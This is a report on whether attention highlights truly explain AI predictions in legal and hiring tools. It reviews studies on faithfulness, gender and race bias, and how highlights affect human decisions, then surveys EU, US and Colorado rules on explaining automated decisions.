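|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence kept with the passages alone (higher is better) | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Confidence lost without the passages (higher is better) | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| F1 with the passages alone (higher is better) | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| F1 without the passages (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.52 |

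Attention did about as well as random choice on the two confidence measures, which the researchers normalised against a blank text. But when the model read only the chosen passages, attention had the best F1 score of all the methods, close to the 0.77 the model scored on the full text. Attention also did best when the researchers removed the marked words and retrained the model.

These results are compatible. A model might give a violation a 95% probability based on the full text and 60% based on the highlights alone. Its answer and F1 score would stay the same, but its confidence would be much lower. The attention weights therefore seem to find text that is useful for classifying cases, but not the text that made the model so confident about a particular case. A lawyer needs to know what produced that confidence when deciding how far to rely on a prediction. The methods also selected passages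 of different lengths, which can distort the confidence measures, though the retraining test controls for this.

A legal expert read the passages that MaRC and ISR had chosen in ten cases, all of which the Court had decided in favour of the person complaining. The expert saw only these passages and judged whether they supported finding a violation and whether they were enough to infer one. ISR's passages failed on both counts in nine cases, and MaRC's in seven.

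Many of the passages were fragments such as "stated that, based". In a Russian case about an eviction from a flat, most of ISR's passages contained a few words from the end of one paragraph, the number of the next, and part of a date. Namazov and colleagues also asked another expert to choose passages from the same cases. The expert chose whole paragraphs or long stretches that covered the events in order, but fewer words in total than MaRC selected.

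The experts didn't assess plain attention highlights, and with only one judge and ten cases, the counts are rough. The test was also harsher than ordinary use, because a lawyer with a highlighted document can read the words around each passage. MaRC scored best on both confidence measures, but its passages usually failed as legal support, so even a fairly faithful highlight may be no use in an argument.

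### Whether highlights help people decide

*Scalable and explainable legal prediction* (Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues, 2021) reports the most direct test of attention highlights for legal decisions. Its model could predict decisions using attention weights, which also determined the text to highlight as important. In an evaluation with 61 people, the highlights did not demonstrably make human decisions faster or more accurate.

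Highlights have done better as a reading aid. Norkute, Herger and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Explainable AI*, had two experienced Thomson Reuters editors check drafts against the original complaints. The median time was 83 seconds with attention highlights and 148 seconds without. Highlights that marked sentences resembling the draft saved no time.

The editors also trusted the attention highlights more, for doubtful reasons. One said the highlights increased trust "even if it got it wrong", because the program seemed to have looked at the whole case. Another saw no injuries in the shaded text and felt confident that there were none, because the light blue shading would have marked them. But the program processed only about the first 4,800 words of a complaint, and the researchers set the weights for the rest to zero, so an injury described after that point would have been unshaded however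 serious it was. The researchers didn't measure the quality of the edited summaries, so we can't tell from the study whether the editors missed anything. The highlights did help in one case, when an editor used the highlighted text to correct a draft that wrongly described an insurance dispute as a car accident.

Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, ran a much larger experiment with the same program, again with Thomson Reuters researchers on the team. They asked 206 law students to read three complaints and answer questions about them. Students whose only AI help was the highlights finished in 941 seconds on average, about 30% less than the 1,338 seconds for students with no AI help. Accuracy was between 85% and 88% in every group, and the highlights didn't change how strong the students thought each case was.

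Students who saw only the highlights, without the summary the highlights were supposed to explain, were the fastest. Students who saw both were slower. The fastest group used the highlights to get through a document, which is little evidence of whether highlights would help them judge a prediction.

The researchers also deliberately excluded bad output. Of 100 complaints, they considered only the 58 whose summaries two attorneys had both rated ready to publish, and they left the effect of AI mistakes for later work. In a separate analysis of the same experiment, *Effects of XAI on Legal Process*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2023) found that students spent the same share of their time on each part of a document with or without highlights. This suggests that the highlights did not make students skip the rest of the document, at least when the AI was right.

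### A rule and the facts that meet it

A cause of a prediction is anything in the input that changed the model's output. A legal reason is more definite, consisting of a rule that sets conditions and facts that meet them. In a dispute over a web address, for example, a trademark owner who wants the address transferred must establish that it is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark, that its holder has no right or legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered it and is using it in bad faith.

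Suppose a complaint proves the similarity and the lack of any right but includes nothing on bad faith. It should fail because of that omission, but a program can't highlight missing text. The display would still colour something, perhaps the strong passage about the trademark, next to a prediction that the complaint will fail.

The features that cause a model's prediction may also not be valid legal reasons for it. Branting (2020), in *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction*, notes that models often rely on statistical features of a text that are unrelated to the merits. Knowing that certain law firms or judges are associated with certain outcomes can help a litigant plan, but a judge can't cite a law firm's name as grounds for a decision. Conversely, a passage can contain an excellent legal reason that had no effect on the model.

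A losing party can challenge a judge's written reasons by arguing that the judge chose the wrong rule or that the facts don't meet it, even if the judge also had motives that the judgment doesn't mention. The party can't challenge a shaded sentence this way, because the shading doesn't show which rule the sentence is supposed to satisfy.

Even highlights made for one particular statute can mislead. Pawar and colleagues describe an Indian case in which two bank officials allegedly inserted a false clause into a minutes book. Section 465 of the Indian Penal Code applies because it punishes forgery in general. Section 467 covers only the forgery of certain documents, such as wills and valuable securities, and a minutes book isn't one of them. If a tool wrongly predicted section 467 and highlighted the sentence about the false clause, the highlight would look sensible because the sentence does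 describe a forgery. Users might then miss the error, though Pawar and colleagues expect them to discard wrong predictions easily when the explanation makes no sense.

Lawyers in common-law countries such as the UK and the US also reason from earlier cases, and highlights in the current case can't show this reasoning. *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models* (Valvoda and Cotterell, 2024) estimated how much each of more than 8,000 training cases influenced a model's predictions, and compared these estimates with the precedents judges relied on. The rank correlation was at most 0.18. Models that predicted outcomes better did not necessarily match the judges' use of precedent better.

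Some researchers try to connect a model's evidence to legal rules. Mumford et al. use attention to link the facts of a case to named legal factors under the right to a fair trial, then apply explicit rules to those factors to reach an outcome. Branting describes a similar system for web-address disputes. One set of models predicts 46 factual features from the text, such as "The domain name contains Complainant's trademark entirely", and another model predicts the outcome from those features. A user can check each feature against the complaint and see which of the three conditions it concerns. The approach requires past decisions with written findings. Branting also found very little research on what people without a lawyer need from such explanations.

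## Highlighted words in hiring and admissions tools

A hiring tool matches a candidate's history to an employer's list of requirements, much as a legal tool matches facts to a rule. Highlights look well suited to this, because if a job posting asks for Python and the tool shades "Python" in the résumé, the recruiter can see at once which requirement the word relates to. Researchers have also used highlights to check whether a model judges people by their gender, with discouraging results.

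### Matching a résumé to a job

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancing Person-Job Fit for Talent Recruitment*, describe a model that reads a job posting and a résumé, using attention throughout, and predicts whether the candidate passed the interviews. They trained and tested it on applications to a Chinese technology company, drawn from 12,796 successful and 1,058,547 failed ones.

The model weights the words within each job requirement, then the requirements themselves. For each requirement, it weights the words in each of the candidate's past jobs and projects by how well they match, and finally it weights the jobs and projects. The résumé highlights come from the weights that link a requirement to the candidate's words. In one example, for a requirement about social networks and forums, the phrase "WeChat public platform" was highlighted more darkly than a mention of an ordering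 app, which fits the requirement only loosely.

The weights for a requirement add up to 1 within each past job, even if nothing in that job fits, so Qin and colleagues go too far when they treat darker shading as a sign of how well a phrase satisfies the requirement. A recruiter therefore can't use the shading to compare two candidates.

A dark word may also count for little in the end. Leaving aside the mixing between words and between jobs, the model computes roughly:

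word's share of the candidate's profile = weight of the past job × the word's average weight over all requirements

Suppose a posting has six requirements, about the average in this data. A word with a weight of 0.6 for one requirement and 0 for the others has an average weight of 0.1. If it comes from an old job with a weight of 0.1, its share is 0.01. Another word has a weight of 0.2 for every requirement and comes from a job with a weight of 0.7, so its share is 0.14. A recruiter looking at the highlights for that one requirement would see the less important word in the darker shade.

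The model was right for 75.6% of test applications, half of which had succeeded. A simpler network without attention got 71.6%, so the attention steps probably help. But the only evidence that the highlights explain anything is a few examples, and Qin and colleagues did not test the highlights on recruiters. The model learned from the company's past decisions, so it could have learned any prejudice behind them, even though the company had deleted personal information from the records.

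### What recruiters see in products

LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant is probably the best-known product that gives recruiters reasons for its recommendations. It turns a job description into a list of qualifications and matches them to LinkedIn profiles, and it became available to all customers in September 2025, according to the trade newsletter ERE Weekly. *LinkedIn's Talent Solution*, a description by the analyst firm Brandon Hall Group, says that recruiters get "clear explanations of why they match the role requirements" for each shortlisted candidate. The assistant also learns recruiters' preferences from their feedback on candidates, according to SHRM's *LinkedIn Debuts AI Agent to Streamline Recruiting Tasks*.

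It is unclear from these descriptions how the assistant produces its reasons. They might come from the calculation that shortlisted the candidate, or a language model might write them afterwards. Writing them afterwards would have the same drawback as letting a second model pick the evidence for a medical code.

Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, looked at dashboards that other vendors of personnel software advertise as using AI. Most did not label the results as AI-generated, and none of the scores they examined came with an explanation. In a dashboard advertised by CVViZ, a résumé-screening product, the top candidate had an A grade but a much lower "skill match" than the candidates below, with no explanation. They worked from advertising material, so paying customers may see more.

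Some tools display simple bars instead of highlighted words. ResyMatch.io's bars show how far a résumé meets each criterion, according to *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024). None of these products is known to take its explanations from attention weights.

### Gendered words in online biographies

Recruiters who search for candidates online need to know each person's occupation. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations, removed the sentence that named the occupation, and trained three kinds of model to predict the occupation from the remaining text, including a recurrent network with an attention step.

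The models did not recognise men and women equally well. The simplest one, which only registers whether each word occurs, identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the model recognised, so a recruiter who relied on it would see a pool with an even smaller share of women.

De-Arteaga and colleagues then deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" and trained the models again. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and the gaps between men and women shrank, but some stayed large. Another model still predicted a person's gender correctly from the cleaned biographies 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

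The researchers used attention weights to find out which of the remaining words revealed gender. They added up the weights that the gender-predicting model put on each word, and "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female" had the highest totals. The network that predicted occupations put more weight on "women" for every occupation when it had trained on the cleaned biographies. They concluded that this network was using such words as proxies for gender.

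The conclusion is probably right, but the attention weights are weak evidence for it. If names and pronouns held 20% of the weight in a biography, deleting them would raise the weight on "women" from 0.04 to 0.05, even if the network scored the remaining words exactly as before.

The network also put weight on "women" for occupations in which it recognised men and women about equally well. A highlighted gender word therefore does not prove that the model's results are unfair.

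The paper's best evidence of bias came from a test that did not use highlights. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the test biographies, swapped gendered words such as "he" and "she", and ran the models again. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies with the simplest model, 12.2% with a model that averages the meanings of the words, and 4.6% with the attention network. With 99,335 test biographies, even 4.6% means that the prediction depended on gendered words for about 4,600 people. Among the female rappers whom the simplest model recognised only after the swap, it had originally classified 14.7% as fashion models.

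### Highlights that leave gender out

Pruthi and colleagues used the same collection to test whether people can spot a biased model from its highlights. They narrowed the task to telling surgeons from other physicians and kept only one in ten of the female surgeons and male physicians, which made gender a strong clue. Their BiLSTM was right 96.4% of the time, but only 93.3% after they anonymised the gendered words and retrained it, so the original model was using those words.

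Three graduate students who knew nothing about the research then read 50 biographies for each of three kinds of highlights. Each biography came with the predicted occupation and highlighted words, and the students said whether they thought gender had influenced the prediction. After each set of 50, they rated from 1 to 4 how far the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions. All three models were about 96% accurate and relied on gender.

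| Highlights | Predictions judged gender-influenced | Trust in the highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention weights | 66% | 3.00 |
| Weights that play gender down | 0% | 2.67 |
| Weights made as different as possible from the original | 0% | 1.00 |

The students distrusted the last kind of highlighting because it mostly marked a single uninformative word. The highlights that downplayed gender still marked sensible words such as "medicine". Highlights can thus leave out a feature the model uses, and readers may still find them believable.

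The sample was only three students, none of them a recruiter, and the difference between 3.00 and 2.67 is one point in total. But the students agreed almost perfectly on which predictions gender had influenced, probably because they were checking whether a gendered word was shaded. A larger group would probably do the same.

The students' 66% is also an unreliable measure of how many predictions were biased. A model trained without the gendered words got nearly as many biographies right, so gender may have decided far fewer cases. Pruthi and colleagues could have checked by swapping the gendered words, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did.

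The same problem could arise in university admissions. Pruthi and colleagues trained models on recommendation letters to predict which applicants a graduate programme had accepted. The letters ended with the student's rank and percentile. A BERT model was right 74.7% of the time with these entries and 68.2% without them. Versions that gave the entries almost no attention weight still scored between 75.2% and 76.7%. An admissions officer who saw those weights as highlights would think the prediction was based on the letter's prose, when the rank and percentile had contributed a good deal. The researchers did not show the letters to admissions staff.

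### Accurate highlights and wrong recommendations

Highlights that accurately reflect what the model relies on can also fail to help people catch its errors. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people recruited online to decide whether each of 14 biographies belonged to a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw an AI recommendation for each biography and earned a small bonus for every right answer.

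The researchers built two simple models. One used job-related words such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other used words that predict gender, some obvious, such as "husband", and some less so, such as "dance" and "engineering". The highlights came from LIME, not attention weights. LIME estimates each word's influence by removing words and measuring how the output changes. One group of participants saw the job-word model's highlights, another saw the gender-word model's, and a third saw none.

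Both models gave the same recommendations for the 14 biographies, and eight were right. The six errors all followed the stereotype. The models labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors. Participants were right 59.5% of the time without highlights, 56.9% with job words highlighted and 58.0% with gender words highlighted. The differences were not significant. Anyone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 57.1%, so the highlights did not help people find the errors.

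The highlighted words changed how fair the AI seemed. On a scale from 1 to 5, people gave a fairness rating of 3.53 to the model that used job-related words and 2.54 to the one that used gender-related words, although both made the same recommendation for every person. A vendor could make a tool look fairer by changing which words it uses, without changing its recommendations.

People who thought the AI least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, while those who thought it most fair overrode 31%. They rejected right and wrong recommendations in about the same proportions however fair they thought it was. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's University of Texas summary of the study, reports a difference of 4.5 percentage points between the two highlighted groups.

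The overrides did make one kind of error more equal between men and women. Without highlights, participants mistook female professors for teachers 19.3 percentage points more often than male professors. Highlighting gender words reduced the gap to 9.7 points, mainly because participants became more likely to call women professors and men teachers, whether or not this was correct. Highlighting job words widened the gap. An employer who cares about equal error rates might therefore prefer highlighted gender words, even though they make the tool look worse.

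The participants were not recruiters, and the researchers left out biographies that were too easy to classify. The AI's recommendations were also wrong far more often than a company would accept. People might catch more errors if the mistakes were more obvious.

### Tests with résumés and HR staff

Cecil and colleagues used a task closer to a recruiter's work. Each participant judged 16 two-page résumés against a list of criteria for the post of head of quality management at a car company. Half of the résumés were suitable. All participants except those in the control groups also saw the result of a supposed prescreening, which was right in 75% of cases.

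One of the five experiments tested 242 people who worked in human resources (HR) and showed them no highlights. Those who got no advice were right 68.2% of the time. Those who got advice were right 71.4% of the time when it was correct and 55.9% when it was wrong. Whether the advice supposedly came from an AI tool or a colleague made no significant difference to performance. Students in a similar experiment did about as well as the HR staff, so the researchers used students to test explanations.

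Two of those experiments coloured the résumé words that were supposedly important to the tool's advice. One gave 328 students a minute per résumé, and the other gave 143 students unlimited time. After wrong advice, the highlights raised the odds of a right decision by 26% with the time limit and lowered them by 25% without it. Neither effect was statistically significant, and their opposite directions suggest that both were due to chance. Because the prescreening tool was fictitious, these experiments can't show which words a real model would highlight when it makes a mistake.

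Another experiment, with 320 students, replaced the highlights with a bar for each criterion, green if the candidate met it and red if not. Cecil and colleagues expected contradictions to stand out, such as a full set of green bars beside the verdict "unsuitable". The bars did not improve decisions. After wrong advice, the bars raised students' confidence in their own decisions by 0.34 points on a seven-point scale.

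Kalff and Simbeck tested 410 HR managers in Germany on a recreated dashboard that ranks candidates. Each manager first saw a version without explanations, then one of three versions with them. The version closest to highlights listed important features, such as "work experience", beside each candidate. Another gave what-if statements, and the third listed the ranking criteria. All three raised the managers' ratings of the dashboard by 0.2 to 0.3 points out of 5.

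The managers' understanding mostly did not improve. Kalff and Simbeck counted correct answers about five factual statements, each with three possible answers, so guessing would give 1.7 on average. Managers who rated their own knowledge of AI as high went from 1.98 to 3.35 with the list of features, but this group started unusually low, and some of the gain may be a return to normal. The list made no significant difference to other managers' scores, and the ranking criteria lowered scores at every level of AI knowledge. The study did not test whether managers would accept a wrong ranking.

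Even recommendations without any explanation strongly affect people's choices. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people pick three candidates to interview in each scenario, across 1,526 scenarios. Each scenario had two white men and two Asian, Black or Hispanic men, all equally qualified, plus an unqualified fifth candidate (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025). Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases.

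Highlights would probably not reveal this kind of bias. The recommended candidates were qualified, so a tool could accurately highlight relevant experience in every résumé it recommended. The recruiter would have to notice that the tool kept passing over equally good candidates of another race. *How Input Explanation and Bias Forewarning Shape Users' Overreliance* (Gao, Xu and Liu, 2025) announces an experiment on whether fuller explanations and a warning about bias help people notice it in AI hiring, but reports no results.

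### Auditing a tool by changing the input

Some laws now require bias audits of hiring tools, and an auditor may start with the highlighted words. The absence of highlighted gendered words is not evidence that the model ignored gender. The display may fail to highlight a word that the model uses, neighbouring words may carry the same information, or the model may rely on a word like "dance" that the auditor doesn't recognise as a proxy for gender.

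A better test is to copy real applications, changing only the name, pronouns or other signs of gender, and run both sets through the tool. The auditor then reports how many decisions change and whether the changes favour one group. If the tool ranks candidates, the auditor should also compare scores and positions, because a small change in score can push someone off a shortlist. The auditor only needs to be able to run the tool, so the vendor does not have to reveal how it works.

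A swap test finds only the effects of features the auditor thinks to change. If a tool deletes names and pronouns before scoring, swapping them doesn't affect the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues still found gaps between men and women in models trained without names and pronouns. The auditor should therefore also compare how often the tool recognises qualified men and qualified women. This is harder for tools that score job applications than for tools that predict occupations, because the usual record of who was qualified is the employer's own past decisions, which may be biased.

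Wilson and colleagues measured bias by outcomes. They gave three language models job descriptions and résumés with added signs of race, such as names and student associations, and counted who made the top 10%. For high-status jobs, white candidates took 83.5% of those places against Black candidates and 61% against Hispanic candidates. These figures do not show how biased any hiring product is, because the researchers used artificial résumés and chose models that earlier work had found to be biased. An auditor could run the same count on a product without looking at the highlighted words.

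## What the law requires by way of explanation

An auditor can run a hiring tool thousands of times, but a rejected applicant gets one decision and perhaps one document. Suppose a tool gives a résumé a low score, a recruiter accepts the score, and the applicant asks why. The employer sends back the résumé with "Python" shaded dark and most of the other words pale. As of December 2026, that document would not satisfy any of the main rules on its own. Some rules require a different kind of information, one applies only if the decision was automated, and several do not apply yet.

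Most rules on medical AI concern what a software company must tell the hospital or the doctor. They don't entitle a patient whose X-ray the software misread to an explanation.

| Rule | Who must inform whom | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | The organisation behind an automated decision informs the person | In force |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | The tool's maker informs the organisation that uses it | Start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
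| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The organisation using the tool informs its workers and the people it decides about | Starts on the same dates |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the tool informs the affected person | Formally since August 2026, in practice doubtful |
| US test for decision-support software | The maker informs the clinician, if it wants to stay outside device regulation | In force |
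| US rule on health records | The maker of the record system informs its users | Since January 2025, repeal proposed |
| New York City hiring law | The employer informs the candidate before using the tool | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Colorado law on automated decisions | The organisation using the tool informs the person after a bad outcome | Starts on 1 January 2027 unless a court case delays it |
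| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The company informs the people affected | Since January 2026, with fines on hold for at least a year |

### Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the best hope for a rejected applicant in Europe today. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The regulation's preamble cites online recruiting without human intervention as an example of such a decision. There are exceptions, such as when the person has consented, but even then the organisation must let them bring in a human, give their own view and contest the decision. Under Article 15, the person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

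For years lawyers disagreed about how much information "meaningful" required. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) answered the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found CK's finances too weak. When CK asked how the assessment worked, the agency supplied a score and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". But the score showed very good credit standing, so it could not explain the refusal.

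The judges reasoned that people need the information in order to contest the decision, and that they can't contest reasons they don't understand. They concluded that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not follow either. A complicated system is no excuse for leaving the explanation out. The judges suggested that a national court could accept an explanation that tells the person how far different data would have changed the result.

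"Actually applied" is close to what researchers call faithfulness. Dun & Bradstreet's account was short and easy to understand, but it apparently described a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal. The judges held that, if the national court confirmed the mismatch, the agency would have to explain it. An employer who sends out attention highlights runs the same risk, because the highlights are easy to read but the marked words may have had little effect on the score.

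Faithful shading would probably fall short as well. The applicant is entitled to understand which of their data the tool used, and highlights partly show that. But they don't show whether "Python" helped or hurt, what score the applicant needed, or how close they came. Suppose the shortlist required 60 points and the applicant got 57. The employer could run the résumé again with changes:

| Change to the résumé | Score |
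|---|---|
| None | 57 |
| "Python" removed | 55 |
| First name changed | 57 |
| Two-year gap in employment filled | 63 |

The employer could then write: "You would have made the shortlist without the gap between 2019 and 2021." This is the form the judges suggested, and the employer can write it without access to the model's weights. The shaded résumé was useless because the gap kept the applicant off the shortlist, and a gap has no words to shade. An applicant who spent those two years on parental leave would now have some basis for a discrimination claim.

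The applicant's claim is weakest on the word "solely", because a recruiter did look at the score. An earlier CJEU ruling, on the German credit agency SCHUFA, helps the applicant somewhat. Arthur Cox's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects* explains that a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The employer might therefore fall within the rule if the recruiter nearly always follows the score, but not if the recruiter really weighs it, and the applicant can't see which happened. The ruling also concerned a credit agency and a separate lender, so it is less certain that it applies to a tool the employer runs itself.

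A misdiagnosed patient usually has no right to an explanation of the system's output, because that right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, and a doctor signs the report. The patient still has a general right under Article 15 to a copy of their own data. In CK's case, the judges treated the credit profile the agency had generated as something CK could ask to see. A heat map drawn on a patient's own X-ray and stored in their file is probably personal data too. The patient could then obtain the heat map without having any right to learn what its colours mean.

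### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on providers, who develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, who use them at work. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as choosing among job applicants or helping a court research and interpret facts and law. They also include AI in products that already need outside safety approval under the laws in Annex I, such as many medical devices. The entry on courts does not cover lawyers who use prediction tools to advise clients.

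In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the preamble of the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the delay was due to late technical standards and late national authorities. So in December 2026 no employer or hospital has to comply with Articles 13, 14 or 26.

Under the amended Article 111, the EU AI Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was sold before that date, later units of the same model are exempt too. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. A private employer could therefore keep using an unchanged 2026 hiring tool in 2029 without any of these duties. The exemption covers deployers as well as providers, so it seems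 to remove the applicant's right to an explanation under the Act too.

Article 13 covers what the provider tells the deployer. According to the European Commission's page *Article 13*, the system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply "concise, complete, correct and clear" instructions that cover the intended purpose, the level of accuracy and the known risks. The instructions must also describe what the system can do to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a provider doesn't have to offer a heat map.

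A provider who chooses to offer an attention map must also supply correct instructions for it. These would have to include what belongs in a good caption, such as the layer and the colour scale. The provider also could not claim that red marks the reason for the answer unless somebody had tested this.

Article 14 concerns human oversight, meaning a person's ability to notice that a system is wrong and to correct, override or stop it. According to the European Commission's page *Article 14*, providers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, halt the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

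Article 14 mentions "interpretation tools and methods" only as an example of what helps people read the output, and vendors will naturally count heat maps among them. But if a plausible map makes users quicker to accept wrong answers, as the boxes in Prinster and colleagues' X-ray experiment made physicians quicker to accept advice, it works against the article's aim of keeping people alert to automation bias. Providers should have to show that the display does more good than harm, though the article does not specify how.

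Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and that its drafting history doesn't explain why. They also argue that the causes of the bias don't match the way the Act divides responsibility. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how many X-rays a radiologist has to read in an hour.

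The European Commission's page *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers, such as hospitals and employers. They must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, monitor the system, suspend it if it seems dangerous, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers of Annex III systems must also tell the people they make decisions about that they are using such a system.

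A résumé shaded to show a model's attention would meet none of these duties, because none of them concerns the reasons for a particular decision. But the notice may help the applicant more than the shading would, because someone who never learns that software scored their résumé has no reason to ask about it. The logs may later help a court reconstruct what the tool did.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act comes closest to what the applicant wants. According to the European Commission's page *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. The decision must rest on the output of an Annex III system and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions in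 which a human took part, which are the ones where someone sees a heat map.

The shaded résumé doesn't describe the system's role, such as whether the tool rejected the applicant outright, ranked them 40th of 200, or gave advice that the recruiter could have ignored. It also omits the main elements of the decision, which might include things the recruiter noticed and the tool never processed. A useful answer needs no shading and might read: "The software ranked 200 applications, and a recruiter read the first 30. Yours was 40th, mainly because of the gap in employment."

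Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, because the EU didn't include it in the part of the Act it postponed. But it covers only "high-risk" systems, and the article that defines them doesn't apply until December 2027, so an employer could argue that Article 86 covers nothing until then. It also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, it is likely to have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR.

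Article 86 does not entitle a patient misdiagnosed by software to an explanation. It covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and diagnostic software is high-risk because it is a regulated product under Annex I. Annex III does include systems that decide how urgently emergency patients need treatment, so a patient whom such a system gave low priority could ask for an explanation.

### American rules for medical software

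In US federal law, explanation matters mainly in determining which software the FDA regulates. Under a 2016 amendment, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not process or analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information about a patient or from sources such as guidelines, it must support a health professional with recommendations, and it must let the professional "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

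Adding a heat map to an X-ray can't exempt software from regulation as a device. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), treats any program that analyses a medical image as a device, however well the program explains its answer. This includes software that only measures a structure or locates a suspected nodule. A program may still be exempt if it instead reads a radiologist's written report, such as one describing a BI-RADS category 4 lesion on a mammogram.

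A product regulated as a medical device doesn't have to explain its outputs either. The FDA cleared most of the imaging products in McNamara and colleagues' review even though they gave no explanation for their outputs. A manufacturer has to show that its product is safe and effective for its stated use, which it can do with accuracy figures.

The independent review condition matters for tools that read text, like the diagnosis model that van Aken and colleagues tested on admission notes. The FDA recommends that developers state such a tool's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the inputs it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they built the algorithm, what data they used and how well it performed in studies. For each patient, the tool should show relevant information and flag unknowns, such as missing or corrupted values. The FDA also says that clinicians understand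 a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic, for instance by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline.

Highlighted words would supply only a small part of this. Shading on "swollen ankles" and "breathless" shows a doctor where to look in the note, but it doesn't match either symptom to a criterion, and it can't show that a blood test is missing. A doctor could still review the diagnosis independently by reading the whole note, but reviewing the basis of the software's recommendation is harder because an attention weight has no meaning that a doctor could check against medical knowledge.

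In the guidance, the FDA also warns of automation bias, such as following bad advice or failing to act because no prompt appeared. It doesn't think the condition about independent review can be met in urgent, critical decisions, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. National Law Review notes that the 2026 version dropped most of its language on urgency from the condition about recommendations and added new language on it to the condition about independent review, so urgency now matters mainly because it leaves less time for checking.

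The guidance is not binding, and companies may meet the condition in other ways. They also decide for themselves, at least at first, whether their software is exempt. This gives them a commercial reason to add a display that looks like a basis for review. The same law exempts administrative tools, so billing software that suggests diagnosis codes mostly falls outside these rules.

A separate federal rule covers electronic health records. Since January 2025, developers of certified record systems that supply predictive tools have had to show users a standard list of facts about each tool, including its purpose, its training data and how it was tested for accuracy and fairness. The list describes the tool in general, so the rule doesn't require a heat map for each patient, and providing one wouldn't satisfy it. In December 2025 the federal office in charge proposed removing these requirements,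 so hospitals would be unwise to count on them.

### Hiring laws in New York City and Colorado

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. An independent auditor must have checked the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit. Candidates who live in the city must get at least ten business days' notice, which must list the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The law gives the applicant with the shaded résumé no right to learn why they were rejected.

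The audit counts outcomes and ignores highlighting altogether. Its central figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = share of a group that the tool selects / share selected in the group it selects most often

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. This ratio detects the kind of bias that Wilson and colleagues measured in language models. The law doesn't forbid using a tool with a low ratio, although other anti-discrimination laws might. The city's rules apply the law only to tools whose output heavily outweighs or replaces human judgment, so an employer who treats the score as one factor among many can argue that the law doesn't apply.

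Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the governor signed the new version on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. The law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* lists decisions about employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential government services.

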